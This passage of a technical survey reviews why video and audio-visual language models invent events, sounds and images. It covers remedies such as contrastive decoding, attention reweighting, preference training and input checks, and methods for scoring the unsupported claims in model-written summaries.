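How much a remedy can help depends on where the model lost the evidence. In *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*, Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to read the correct answer from the internal values of Qwen2.5-VL-7B at six stages of processing. In some tasks, the classifier could recover the answer from the visual encoder but did no better than chance by the last layers of the language model, so later processing overrode evidence that the encoder had captured. In other tasks, the classifier was near chance at every stage. A correction late in processing might recover the evidence in the first case, but not in the second, where the model never captured it.

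*Contrastive decoding* is a correction of this late kind. At each step it runs the model on the real video and on a degraded copy, which still shows the objects and the setting but contains less evidence about events. A word that scores equally well with both probably owes its score to expectation. The method therefore favours words that lose support when the video gets worse:

score(*w*) = (1 + α) · *z*ᵣₑₐₗ(*w*) − α · *z*_degraded(*w*).

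Here *z* is the model's raw score for the word *w*, before it converts scores into probabilities, and α sets the strength of the correction. In this invented example, α is 0.5. A man knocks over a cup, and the model is about to choose the verb in "the man ___ the coffee".

| Next word | Score with real video | Score with degraded copy | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| drinks | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.05 |
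| spills | 2.8 | 1.8 | 3.30 |
| sells | 0.0 | −7.0 | 3.50 |

The model would write "drinks" without the correction. The correction ranks "spills" above "drinks", but it ranks the absurd "sells" above both because the score for "sells" fell sharply with the degraded copy. The method therefore includes a cutoff, which in one version keeps only words whose original probability is at least a fraction β of the most probable word's. "Sells" has about 5% of the probability of "drinks", so a β of 0.1 removes it and the model writes "spills".

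Now suppose the spill fell between two sampled frames. If neither copy contains any evidence of it, both give about the same scores, and (1 + α)*z* − α*z* is just *z*. The model writes "drinks", as it would have anyway.

Zhang and colleagues introduced a form of this called Temporal Contrastive Decoding, which makes the degraded copy by dropping frames, for example from 32 to eight. It raised the accuracy of three open models on *EventHallusion*'s yes/no questions by 2.0 to 3.2 points. Using a copy with only one frame slightly reduced accuracy, so the number of frames kept matters.

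The gains look smaller on later models. In *Relaxing Anchor-Frame Dominance for Mitigating Hallucinations in Video Large Language Models*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026; not the *Moment-Video* group) found no overall gain for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the same questions and a gain of less than one point for Qwen3-VL-8B. The method also roughly doubled the time per answer in their efficiency test.

### Changing attention and internal representations

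*Mitigating Video Hallucinations via Attention-Guided Representation Perturbation* (Cai, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) keeps the contrast but makes the degraded copy inside the model, by altering the visual tokens as they enter the language model. When the model is about to write the first word of its answer, the method measures *m*, the share of the model's attention (its weighting of earlier tokens) that goes to the visual tokens. It then changes those tokens in small steps, each in the direction that most reduces *m*, and stops at a fixed limit so that the copy remains recognisable. The altered tokens serve as the degraded copy in the formula above for the rest of the answer.

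The method of Cai and colleagues tailors the copy to each video and question, and it generally works better than dropping frames. On an *EventHallusion* score that combines yes/no answers and descriptions, it raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B from 40.2% to 51.5%, compared with 43.0% for dropped frames. The 7B version rose only from 49.2% to 52.3%, and another method, which contrasts the video with a reversed copy, did marginally better. But reversal cut the 7B model's score on a general video test from 53.5% to 46.5%, while Cai and colleagues' method slightly raised it.

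An alternative is to make the model give more attention to the video and let it answer, but accuracy fell in three of four settings when Cai and colleagues tried this. They say the extra attention may go to parts of the picture unrelated to the question.

Their method took about four to six times as long as ordinary decoding in the timing tests, and it needs access to the model's internal values. Cai and colleagues also say that errors from missed or badly encoded evidence may remain, as the arithmetic in the coffee example would suggest.

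In their study of anchor frames, Liu and colleagues added up the attention that each frame receives and found that some models concentrate it on one position almost regardless of the video. With eight frames, Video-LLaVA favoured the first and LLaVA-NeXT-Video the seventh. The attention stayed on that position even when the researchers replaced the frame with a black image. Hiding the favoured frame from most of LLaVA-NeXT-Video's layers raised its accuracy on another hallucination test from 27.1% to 29.3%, while hiding a random frame reduced it slightly.

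Their remedy shifts attention to neglected frames. In the middle and late layers, it gives each frame *i* a gap *g*ᵢ between 0 and 1, where 0 belongs to the frame with the highest average attention score and 1 to the frame with the lowest. It then changes the raw attention score *s* of every visual token in that frame to

*s* + (*a* + *c* · *g*ᵢ) · |*s*|.

With *a* at 0.5 and *c* at 0.4, the favoured frame's scores rise by 50% and the most neglected frame's by 90%. In a test on Video-LLaVA with *c* at 0.3, the favoured frame's share of the attention to frames fell from 75% to 20%.

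On *EventHallusion*'s yes/no questions, accuracy rose from 68.2% to 73.8% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 72.1% to 75.8% for Qwen3-VL-8B. The method added only about 6% to the time per answer. The results for Video-LLaVA are more ambiguous. Its accuracy improved greatly on misleading questions and on videos of rare events, where the correct answer is typically no. But it fell from 58.0% to 46.6% on mixed videos, where some questions ask whether anything unexpected happened. A model that had only become more likely to answer no would show much the same pattern. Spreading attention across eight frames also cannot recover what happened between them.

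### Training on true and false captions

Preference training changes the model itself. Lu and colleagues used direct preference optimisation, in which each training example has a preferred answer *y*⁺ and a rejected one *y*⁻ for the same video and request *x*. Training minimises

−log σ( λ [ log π(*y*⁺|*x*)/π₀(*y*⁺|*x*) − log π(*y*⁻|*x*)/π₀(*y*⁻|*x*) ] ),

where π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ the probability under the original model, σ a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and λ a constant. The loss falls when the true caption gains probability relative to the false one.

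The researchers built training pairs from 148 videos that were not in their test. Each pair had a request to describe a particular interval, a preferred answer that described the event truthfully, and a rejected answer that gave a false version of it. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 4,000 pairs whose false answers used details from elsewhere in the video, on 4,000 whose false answers used details foreign to the video, and on both sets together.

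| Training pairs | Aggregation ratio | Overall accuracy on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3% | 15.9% |
| Borrowed details | 6.0% | 16.2% |
| Foreign details | 8.6% | 16.0% |
| Both | 8.4% | 16.4% |

Borrowed details cut the ratio by 27.7%, and the model's score on a general video test rose slightly. Foreign details didn't help with aggregation errors, which suggests that a model learns to avoid only the specific mistake it is trained on. Adding foreign details to the borrowed ones eliminated the gain.

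The reduction was only 2.3 percentage points, and the model got about 16% of pairs right both before and after training, which is worse than tossing a coin. The same process produced the false captions for training and testing, so the model may have learned partly to recognise GPT-4o's edits. The study did not test whether the model made fewer such errors in its own summaries.

Training can have larger effects. Huang and colleagues list one preference method with a reported gain of 36.5% on Video-LLaVA, though that model started from a low base. In *Beyond Scene Shortcuts* (2026), training a model to focus on actions rather than their surroundings lowered its rate of invented actions by 11 points at four frames per second. Doubling the original model's frame rate from two to four had lowered it by only one point. The trained model also gained 46 points on a separate set of multiple-choice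 questions about actions, but ordinary training on matched material accounted for 41 of them, so practice at the task explains much of that improvement.

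## Sounds inferred from pictures, and descriptions of missing input

A model that receives both pictures and sound often uses one to fill in the other, rather than using each to check the other. If a police car is visible, the model may report a siren that is not on the soundtrack. If someone mentions a knife, it may report seeing one that is never shown. In the extreme case, the model describes a file it never received.

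### How one sense fills in for another

An audio-visual language model adds a sound encoder to the design described in the previous section, so it writes from audio tokens as well as visual ones. However, it can describe a sound without using the audio tokens. In most training videos, a visible dog barks and a falling object makes a thud, so a model can often describe the sound correctly from the pictures alone and get full marks on an ordinary test.

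Inferring sounds from pictures fails when only one of the two is available, as in the silent opening of an NYPD recording or when a sleeve covers the lens.

### Muted and swapped soundtracks

Researchers test for the shortcut by changing the soundtrack and leaving the pictures unchanged. In *When Eyes and Ears Disagree*, Ye, Zeng and colleagues (2025) introduced a small test of this kind, AV-ConfuseBench. They took 39 videos of several instruments playing together, muted one instrument and asked the model whether its sound was present. They told the model in the prompt that some instrument was muted, and the correct answer to all 73 questions was no.

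Video-LLaMA2 answered correctly 2.7% of the time, Baichuan-Omni 5.5%, Qwen2.5-Omni 9.6%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 28.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 68.5%. Random guessing would score 50%. But the correct answer is always no, so a model that denied every sound would score 100%. The figures therefore reflect both a model's ability to detect sounds and its tendency to say yes or no.

In a second task, Ye and colleagues replaced the soundtracks of 20 videos with wind, rain, birdsong, thunder or an electric drill, and asked models for open-ended descriptions. On a scale from 0 to 5, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 4.7 for describing the pictures and 2.8 for describing the sound. Qwen2.5-Omni averaged 4.3 and 1.0.

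*When Vision Speaks for Sound* (Wen, Mo and colleagues, 2026) added the missing control by testing models on both original and altered clips. The videos showed accidents, such as falls and skiing crashes, that lead a viewer to expect a particular noise. In one test, models judged whether original and muted clips had any sound. In another, they judged whether the sound matched the pictures in original clips and in clips with another video's soundtrack.

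| Model | Any sound? Original | Any sound? Muted | Does it match? Original | Does it match? Swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 13.4% | 93.6% | 18.3% |
| Ming-Omni 2.0 | 95.7% | 54.9% | 90.1% | 15.5% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 100% | 19.0% | 95.8% | 4.9% |
| Nemotron 3 Omni | 66.2% | 4.2% | 88.7% | 19.9% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 99.3% | 2.1% | 89.4% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 95.1% | 0.0% | 75.4% | 37.3% |

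The figures are shares of correct answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a perfect score on the original clips but scored only 13.4% on the muted ones. Five of the six models reported matching sound for more than 80% of the muted clips, but they rarely denied a sound that was there. When Wen and colleagues moved the soundtrack two seconds earlier or later, Qwen3-Omni still called the clip synchronised 98% of the time. Google has since replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it is much newer than the models in AV-ConfuseBench, so the fault persisted after that generation.

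### Sights taken from speech

Speech causes a different problem from a bark or a thud because people talk about things that aren't happening in front of them. *SVHalluc* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026; a different group from the one behind *EventHallusion*) tests this with 2,405 questions about cooking videos, whose presenters often describe what they have already done or are about to do.

Some questions asked whether an object was visible. In half of these cases, the speaker mentioned the object but the video never showed it. The published scores imply that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly answered that the object was visible in about 24% of those cases, and Qwen3-Omni in about 38%. Other questions combined an action from the speech with an object from the video, or the reverse. For example, a presenter might talk about slicing onions while tomatoes are on the board, and the question would be whether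 anyone slices tomatoes. Qwen3-Omni accepted about half of these false events. These errors resemble the aggregation errors in the previous section, but they combine details from the audio and the video.

The models were also poor at placing events in time. When asked whether an event the speaker describes happens before, during or after the speech, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 53.9% of the time and Qwen3-Omni 30.6%, compared with 33.3% for chance. This matters for body-camera footage because an officer who says "I'm going to search the car" has not searched it yet and may never do so.

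Mishearing does not explain the failures. Qwen3-Omni transcribed the speech with a word error rate of about 9%, measured against Whisper's transcript. When Zhang and colleagues added a written transcript to its input, its accuracy rose by two to four points on the questions about objects and combined events, but fell from 61.8% to 49.7% on questions about what was happening on screen while someone spoke. The wrong options for those questions included the event the speaker was describing, so a transcript may make a model more likely to report a described event as one shown on screen.

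### Where the sound gets lost

A model might miss a sound because its encoder never captured it or because later processing discarded it. In *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?*, Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) examined the internal processing of a small version of Qwen2.5-Omni to find out which. They asked the model to describe what it saw and heard in 500 clips, half of which had another video's soundtrack. A judge compared each description with human captions. The average score for sound was 60% on clips with their original soundtrack and 23% on clips with a swapped one.

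The researchers then translated the model's internal values at the audio tokens into the nearest words, which included "drill", "horse" and "keyboard". The judge scored these words 61% for covering the real sounds. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because a loose set of words is easier to score well on than a written description, but the model had clearly captured sounds that it then left out of its description.

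To find where they dropped out, Selvakumar and colleagues blocked attention between tokens by setting attention scores to minus infinity, which reduces their weights to zero so that no information passes. They blocked nine neighbouring layers at a time, cutting new words off from either the audio or the video tokens.

Blocking the video in the last layers improved descriptions of sound on swapped clips by about half, making them nearly as good as those for matched clips. The pictures had been overriding the sound late in processing, much as Sethuraman and colleagues found for visual evidence in some video tasks. On matched clips, blocking the audio made descriptions of sound only about 10% worse, because most of the answer came from the pictures.

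The researchers also gave the pictures and the response so far to Qwen2.5-VL, a related model that has no audio input. About 85% of the words that Qwen2.5-Omni used for sounds were among the vision model's top three predictions. This figure is probably somewhat inflated, because the vision model also had the preceding words, and "flying" is easy to predict after "the sound of a helicopter". In one clip, a helicopter flew over a city while the soundtrack was of a baby crying and a child talking. Qwen2.5-Omni described the sound of a helicopter as "clear and distinct".

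Selvakumar and colleagues suspect that the bias comes from training, since developers often build these systems on vision models and train them mostly on visual examples. The researchers studied open models and mainly non-speech sounds, so the result may not hold for closed models or dialogue.

### When the input is missing altogether

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models about images that were never supplied. Their test, Phantom-0, has 200 questions, ten in each of 20 categories. One asks for the number on a licence plate, and another asks whether a chest X-ray is abnormal. GPT-5 judged whether each response mentioned the missing image or expressed any doubt. A response that did neither counted as a *mirage*.

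The researchers tested GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, some of them in several settings. Averaged over the categories, the models produced mirages more than 60% of the time. Without being given any images, Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas licence plate, BYR 3342, counted exactly 98 people in a crowd and diagnosed a stroke from a brain scan. A clinical note that records a physical examination after a telephone call is the same kind of error.

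An instruction to base all statements on the visual evidence made things worse, raising the rate to between 90% and 100% for most models. The developers' consumer apps detected a missing image more often than the interfaces that programmers use. That advantage largely disappeared when the prompt included the line "Number of attachments: 1". Software that adds such a line automatically could add it even when an upload has failed.

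Asadi and colleagues also ran four of the models on six standard tests without the images or video frames. They define the mirage score as accuracy without the visual input divided by accuracy with it. On MMMU-Pro, a test of university subjects, GPT-5.1 answered 47.9% of questions correctly without images (829 of 1,730) and 76.0% with them, for a mirage score of 63%. The four models' mirage scores averaged between 70% and 80%. These scores include lucky guesses. Choosing randomly among four options would give 25% accuracy, which is 33% of GPT-5.1's accuracy with images. Even so, high accuracy on a visual test is weak evidence that a model used the pictures.

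When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that there was no image and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell on all three tests they tried. On MMMU-Pro it did worse in 23 of 30 subjects. They suggest that a model uses hidden patterns in the questions when it answers as if there were an image, and becomes more cautious when told there isn't one, but they did not establish the mechanism. Test designers who ask models to guess in order to find questions that can be answered without the image will therefore miss some.

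Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace the problem to training, which rewards a model for giving a high probability to the correct answer *A* to a question *Q* about an image *V*. The best possible model that ignores the image has a higher loss than the best model that uses it, but only by

H(*A* | *Q*) − H(*A* | *Q*, *V*) = I(*A*; *V* | *Q*).

Here H is the remaining uncertainty about the answer, and I is the information the image adds to the question. If most answers can be guessed from the questions alone, the penalty for ignoring images is tiny. Standard training data also has no examples with missing images, so the model isn't taught to decline when there is no image.

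All the models in the *Mirage* study are now out of date, but later tests found similar rates in other models. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) reports 57% to 75% for 14 models. Ahmed and colleagues report 45% to 88% for ten models with public weights, but they counted answers about wrong images as well as blank ones, so their figures aren't directly comparable with Phantom-0's. Neither test covers the leading models of late 2026.

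### Removing a sense to see whether it mattered

A model can also answer without using an image it received, and the answer alone doesn't show this. Comparing runs with and without an input can reveal it. For example, someone checking a summary can run the system once on the full recording and once without the soundtrack. If the second summary still says that a man shouted, the claim did not depend on the sound.

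Ahmed and colleagues express this dependence as a number,

G = E[ KL( p(· | *Q*, *V*) ‖ p(· | *Q*, *V*′) ) ],

where KL measures how much two probability distributions differ and *V*′ is another image that could go with the same question. G is zero only if changing the image never changes the model's answers.

In *SVHalluc*, removing the soundtrack raised Qwen3-Omni's accuracy on questions about visible objects from 79.5% to 84.9%, and on combined events from 74.3% to 87.1%, so the speech had misled the model. *AVI-Bench* (2026) likewise reports that most models did better on questions about invented sights and sounds when the misleading audio or video was removed. Removing an input can also expose weaknesses in the questions. With only the soundtrack, Qwen3-Omni scored 80.3% on the combined events, higher than with both sound and pictures. Since these questions ask what is visible, many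 of the false events must be recognisable without the pictures.

The comparison shows whether an input influenced a claim, not whether it supports the claim. In the three-minute example, removing the soundtrack would probably remove the sentence about the man slamming the door, because the slam is heard but not seen, but the recording doesn't show who slammed it. A true claim that two people argued may remain in the summary without the soundtrack, because their gestures also show it. A model's wording and details also vary from run to run, so a single pair of summaries can mislead.

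Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, tested whether the difference can be detected from a model's internal values. They labelled a response mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image. They then paired rephrasings of a question about the same image that had received different labels, and trained a simple classifier on the internal values of two open models with the image present. Its best accuracy was 81%, where chance is 50%. A classifier that used the change in those values between the runs with and without the image reached 97%, but the labels came from comparing the same two runs, which probably made its task easier.

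Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that mirages have two causes. The model either answers from patterns in the text or forms something like a false image internally. Removing guessable questions from the training data would address only the first cause. They present this as a hypothesis because their evidence is correlational.

### Weighting each sense by the question

*MAD* (Chung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies the same comparison at every word, as an extension of contrastive decoding. It first asks the model whether the question needs audio, video or both, and uses the probabilities of those three answers as weights *w*ₐ, *w*ᵥ and *w*_both. It then runs the model with both senses intact, with only the video intact, with only the audio intact, and with neither. Writing *z* for the score that a word gets in each run, the combined score is

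2*z*_both + *z*ᵥ + *z*ₐ + γ[ *w*_both(2*z*_both − *z*ᵥ − *z*ₐ) + *w*ᵥ(*z*ᵥ − *z*_none) + *w*ₐ(*z*ₐ − *z*_none) ],

where γ sets the strength and is 2.5 in the experiments.

In an invented example, a video shows a hammer lying still, and a user asks a model whether there is a hammering sound. The model scores "yes" 1 point above "no" when given both audio and video, 2 points above with video only, and 2 points below with audio only. The two answers tie when it has neither. Ordinary decoding therefore produces "yes", which is wrong. If the model puts all the weight on audio, the lead for "yes" becomes 2 + 2 − 2 + 2.5 × (−2) = −3, and the answer changes to "no". With three equal weights, the lead would be about +3.7 and the answer would still be wrong.

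The method raised Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy from 72.7% to 81.4% on CMM, a test of over-reliance on one source of information, and from 76.9% to 81.6% on AVHBench, a test of identifying whether visible things are audible and audible things are visible. On CMM, Video-LLaMA2 rose from 73.5% to 81.3%. But it reached 79.4% with equal weights, so matching the weights to the question accounts for only about two of the eight points. Matching may help even less with summaries, because describing a whole recording requires both sight and sound. A developer could get around this by asking for the sights and the sounds separately.

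### Training with swapped soundtracks

In *Don't Let the Video Speak*, Baid, Xue and Grauman (2026) report that giving Video-LLaMA2 more video frames lowered its accuracy on questions about sound from 76.8% to 74.0%. In the previous section's studies, more frames generally reduced invented visual events, so a setting that reduces one kind of invention can worsen another.

Their remedy is preference training of the kind that Lu and colleagues used, but with swapped soundtracks. Some training pairs ask what is audible in a swapped clip, and prefer a caption of the new soundtrack to a description of the pictures. Others use one caption of the original sights and sounds, *y*, and train the model towards

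π(*y* | video, original sound) > π(*y* | video, swapped sound).

A model that ignores the soundtrack gives both sides the same probability, so it can't satisfy this condition.

After training on 5,000 pairs, Video-LLaMA2 correctly rejected 82.0% of false sounds on the CMM questions about over-reliance on vision, up from 64.5%. Its accuracy on real sounds fell only from 82.0% to 80.5%. On AVHBench's questions about sound, its accuracy rose by 5.9 points, and two other models gained 5.6 and 2.6 points. None of the methods Baid and colleagues compared detected a brief clink of coins under speech.

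Wen and colleagues trained Qwen3-Omni on shifted, muted and swapped clips, which raised its average accuracy on the three tasks by 28 points. Training it without muted and swapped clips barely helped on those two tasks, which fits the narrow gains that Lu and colleagues found with captions.

A model's overall score may also improve even as it invents more sounds. The training in *Seeing What Should Be Heard* (2026) mainly taught a model to detect audible objects it had missed, but its accuracy on silent objects fell by up to four points. *Empowering Long-form Omni-modal Understanding with Robust Audio Perception* (2026) describes the same trade-off in captions, where models that miss fewer events tend to invent more.

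### Checking that the input arrived

Weighting and training can't help if the pictures or the sound never reached the model. Ordinary software can detect a file with no audio track, a run of black frames or a recording that ends early, and report this to the model and the reader. Sometimes the gap is known in advance, as with Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, which ignores soundtracks. Nothing in its input supports a claim about a sound in its summary of a video.

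A wrong file is harder to detect than a blank one. Miah and colleagues use a separate model to measure how well an image matches the question, and withhold the answer if the match is poor. This reduced the mirage rate from 57–75% to 7.5%. The check classified inputs as related, unrelated or blank with 83.5% accuracy.

Ahmed and colleagues instead train the model to decline. They pair each training question separately with its own image, a blank image, a wrong image of the same kind and an unrelated image, and train the model to say what is wrong in the last three cases. In their tests, this reduced the mirage rate from 45–88% to 3–18% and eliminated mirages about blank images. Most of the remaining errors involved wrong images of the same kind. For body-camera footage, the equivalent would be another officer's video of a similar stop. The training also made models decline some valid images,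 with the share ranging from 3.5% to 25% across four training runs of the same model.

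## Checking each claim against the recording

The safeguards described so far change how a model is trained, or act before or while it writes. None of them prevents every made-up claim, so someone still has to compare the finished summary with the recording. Researchers usually do this one claim at a time.

### From a summary to a rate

The procedure has four steps. First, a person or a language model splits the summary into single claims. For each claim, a checker finds the relevant footage or sound, then decides whether it supports the claim. The last step combines these decisions into a score. The simplest score is the unsupported-claim rate, which was two in eight, or 25%, in the three-minute example.

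The result depends on how the summary is split into claims. "A man in a grey jacket stood on the porch" was one claim in that example, but it could be split into two, one about the man and one about the jacket. The rate for the same summary would then be two in nine, or 22%. Splitting too finely can also hide an error. *FIFA* (Jing, Lai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a video with one person in red clothes and another in a blue hat. If a summary puts both on one person, the fragments "red clothes" and "blue hat" are each true of the video, so checking them separately misses the mistake.

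Finding the right footage matters at least as much. In *Beneath the Scores*, Gong, Sun and Liu (2026) asked three open systems 2,522 questions about long videos. The median video lasted 26 minutes, and the median stretch containing the answer lasted ten seconds. The systems answered 29% to 31% of the questions correctly when given a random stretch of the same length, and 47% to 49% when given the right one. Replacing frames in the right stretch with frames from elsewhere in the video did more harm than removing them, so a checker that looks at the wrong moment may find convincing evidence for the wrong answer.

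### Why saying less lowers the rate

A model can reduce its unsupported-claim rate without describing the recording any better. Suppose a reviewer lists seven things the three-minute summary should report: the six supported claims and the man's request for a lawyer, which the summary left out.

| Version of the summary | Claims | Unsupported | Unsupported-claim rate | Listed items omitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
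| As written | 8 | 2 | 25% | 1 of 7 |
| Without the two unsupported claims | 6 | 0 | 0% | 1 of 7 |
| First two claims only | 2 | 0 | 0% | 5 of 7 |
| As written, plus eight trivial true claims | 16 | 2 | 12.5% | 1 of 7 |

A reader would want the second version, but the third, which says almost nothing, has the same perfect rate. The fourth halves the rate by padding the summary with claims such as that the porch had steps and the officer wore a uniform. *ARGUS*, by Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues, notes that a model could avoid every falsehood by writing nothing. A count of omissions should therefore accompany the rate, and that count requires a list of what the summary should have contained. The rate also gives every claim equal weight, so a wrong jacket colour counts as much as a wrong account of who slammed a door.

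### Turning claims into linked questions

*FIFA* automates the procedure for video. A language model extracts facts from the description, leaving out opinion and analysis. Some are single facts about an object, a property, a relation or the scene. Others, such as "a sad person runs out of a green door", combine everything the description says about an event, which lets the method catch errors like the one with the blue hat. The language model turns each fact into a yes/no question, and a separate video model answers it.

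The questions are linked because some make sense only if the answer to another is yes. If yᵢ is 1 when the answer to question *i* is yes and 0 otherwise, the score for that fact is

sᵢ = yᵢ × ∏ yⱼ,

where the product covers every question *j* that question *i* depends on. The overall score is the average of all the sᵢ, so it is roughly one minus the unsupported-claim rate.

Suppose a summary invents a passenger in a red hat who gets out of a car, and a bystander in the video happens to wear a red hat. The video model might correctly answer no to "Is there a passenger?" and "Did the passenger get out?", but yes to "Is the passenger wearing a red hat?" The summary would then get credit for one of the three facts without links between the questions, and for none with them. The links also make one invented person count as several unsupported facts, so the summary's score falls as it adds more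 detail about that person.

Jing and colleagues compared the scores with human ratings of 60 video descriptions, on a scale from 1 to 5. The correlation was 0.58, compared with 0.46 for the best of the older measures, most of which count words or phrases shared with a reference text. The method extracted facts with about 95% accuracy and converted them into questions with 99% accuracy. Answering the questions was the weak step, with the best video model right 80% of the time.

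That error rate can greatly inflate the measured share of unsupported claims. If ten of 100 claims are unsupported and a checker is right 80% of the time about both supported and unsupported claims, it flags eight of the ten unsupported claims and 18 of the 90 supported ones. The measured rate is then 26% when the true rate is 10%, and fewer than a third of the flags are correct.

A later test of the detectors produced worse results. Chen, Mahmood and Dras (2026), in *Can We Trust Video Hallucination Detectors?* (a different group from the one behind *MoHallBench*), built 2,000 pairs of statements about videos that mostly lasted about 50 seconds. One statement in each pair was true and the other had a single detail changed. To get a pair right, a detector had to accept the true statement and reject the false one. Guessing at random on each statement would get 25% of pairs right. *FIFA* got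 34.6% right, the best result among four purpose-built detectors. It rejected 89% of the false statements, but also 56% of the true ones.

General models did far better when Chen and colleagues asked them directly whether the video supported each statement. Gemini 3 Flash got 83.6% of pairs right, Qwen3.6-27B 81.0% and GPT-5 79.5%. Most models were weaker on actions, the order of events and camera movements than on objects and their properties. Gemini's score fell to 56% for actions in descriptions. The purpose-built detectors rely on older models, so their low scores may be poor evidence about claim splitting itself.

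### Comparing a description with a human one

*ARGUS* (2025) checks a model's description of a video against a human description, rather than having a model check the video. Rawal and colleagues collected 500 clips with detailed human descriptions and had 23 models describe the same clips. GPT-4o, used as a text model, then labeled each sentence in the models' descriptions as supported, contradicted or left undetermined by the human text, and identified the human sentence that was the evidence.

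A sentence without support costs 1. Two supported actions in the wrong order cost 0.1, and an algorithm matches the sentences in the way that gives the lowest total cost, *C*. The invention cost is then

*C* / [(*n* − *d*) + 0.1 × *d*(*d* − 1)/2],

where *n* is the number of sentences and *d* is the number of supported sentences that describe actions. The denominator is meant to be the highest cost possible. To get the omission cost, the researchers swap the two texts and ask which human sentences the model's description supports.

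The invention cost can be higher than the share of unsupported sentences, though the two are easy to confuse. For example, a description might have ten sentences: six supported actions in the right order, one supported description of the scene and three unsupported sentences. The unsupported share is 30%, but the invention cost is 3 / (4 + 1.5), or 55%.

Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest invention cost in the original study, at 41%, with an omission cost of about 60%. GPT-4o's invention cost was about 44%. One version of LLaVA-NeXT-Video had a similar invention cost of 45%, but its omission cost was 85%, which suggests that it avoided errors partly by leaving things out. Most models had a higher omission cost than invention cost, and the two tended to rise together across models (a correlation of 0.65).

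The human description can't include everything. *ARGUS* penalizes an undetermined sentence as much as a contradicted one, so a true detail that the human writer left out counts as an invention. If the reference for the three-minute recording did not mention the blue car, the measured unsupported-claim rate would rise from 25% to 37.5%. Rawal and colleagues reduce this problem with very detailed references, which average 477 words for 26-second clips on average. But fuller references also raise the omission cost, because the model is then penalized for leaving out details that a reasonable summary would skip.

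Reference notes can also be wrong. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, audited 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections that researchers often use to grade AI notes. Every note differed materially from the transcript of its consultation, with an average of 10.7 discrepancies per note in the first collection and 7.1 in the second. In the first collection, the most common discrepancy was a fact missing from the note. An AI note that correctly included one of those facts would lose marks for it.

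Judges don't seem to allow for such gaps unless someone warns them. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested AI judges on a different task, deciding whether a cited document was still in force, and gave them the publisher's record of replacements. When the researchers deleted entries from the record, the judges caught markedly fewer outdated citations than they had from the texts alone, usually without comment. Labelling the record as incomplete brought three of the four judges most of the way back to their performance with the texts alone, including their false alarms.

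### Asking models to reject false events

VideoHallucer, a test from 2024, does not use a reference. It has 1,800 questions about 948 videos, according to *INFACT* (Yang, Min and colleagues, 2026). The questions come in pairs, one about something in the video and one about something false, and a model must answer yes to the first and no to the second. A model that always answers yes therefore gets half the questions right but none of the pairs. *Enhancing Video Representations with Spatiotemporal-Semantic Residual to Mitigate Hallucinations* (2026) lists five categories of error in the test: objects and their relations, timing, details, and two kinds of extrinsic content.

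The newest published scores are for open models, none of them among the leaders of late 2026. Cai and colleagues report 52.0% of pairs for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which their decoding method raised to 53.3%, and 27.9% for the older Video-LLaVA. Gong and colleagues ran five systems on both VideoHallucer and *ARGUS*:

| System | True events accepted | False events rejected | Both right | *ARGUS* invention cost | *ARGUS* omission cost |
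|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 74.6% | 68.8% | 49.6% | 51.2% | 81.6% |
| VideoMind-7B | 76.3% | 64.6% | 46.8% | 55.6% | 83.1% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 76.4% | 64.3% | 46.6% | 55.5% | 82.1% |
| Video-R1 | 81.1% | 55.5% | 42.6% | 66.2% | 83.6% |
| EVA | 88.3% | 45.8% | 39.1% | 53.1% | 82.8% |

EVA is the worst of the five at answering pairs, because it accepts more than half of the false events, but it has the second-lowest penalty for invention when it writes freely. Someone choosing a system to write summaries would reach opposite conclusions about EVA depending on which test they used.

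A yes/no test can miss what a model invents when it writes, because the test covers only the falsehoods its designers thought of. *VideoHallucer* has about two questions per video, whereas *ARGUS* makes about 19 checks. A question also directs the model to the detail at issue. Rawal and colleagues describe a model that confirmed there was one chameleon in a clip and then wrote a description with two. GPT-4o showed the same gap between answering and describing in *EventHallusion*.

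Models can also answer some questions without the video. Given only the text, GPT-4o correctly answered 32.5% of a sample of VideoHallucer's question pairs, where guessing would give 25%. In one category of extrinsic content, it got 61.3% right. Even with the video, correct answers can be poorly grounded. Gong and colleagues examined the evidence behind the correct answers in their own experiment and found that 42% to 65% could lack support in the video.

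### Testing checkers on real inventions

*VidOmni-Bench* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) drew its false events from descriptions that models had written. Five models described 500 videos lasting from four seconds to 90 minutes. Human annotators watched the videos and marked each sentence as correct, incorrect or unknown, producing about 64,000 labelled sentences. The researchers then gave models a video and a full description and asked them to find the incorrect sentences.

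| Model | Incorrect sentences in its own descriptions | Precision as a checker | Recall as a checker | F1 as a checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24.1% | 54.7% | 39.9% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 26.5% | 35.4% | 19.6% | 21.7% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 39.5% | 25.0% | 12.7% | 14.1% |
| Keye-VL 1.5 | 40.6% | 19.1% | 8.4% | 9.6% |
| video-SALMONN 2+ 72B | 44.9% | 8.3% | 5.4% | 5.8% |

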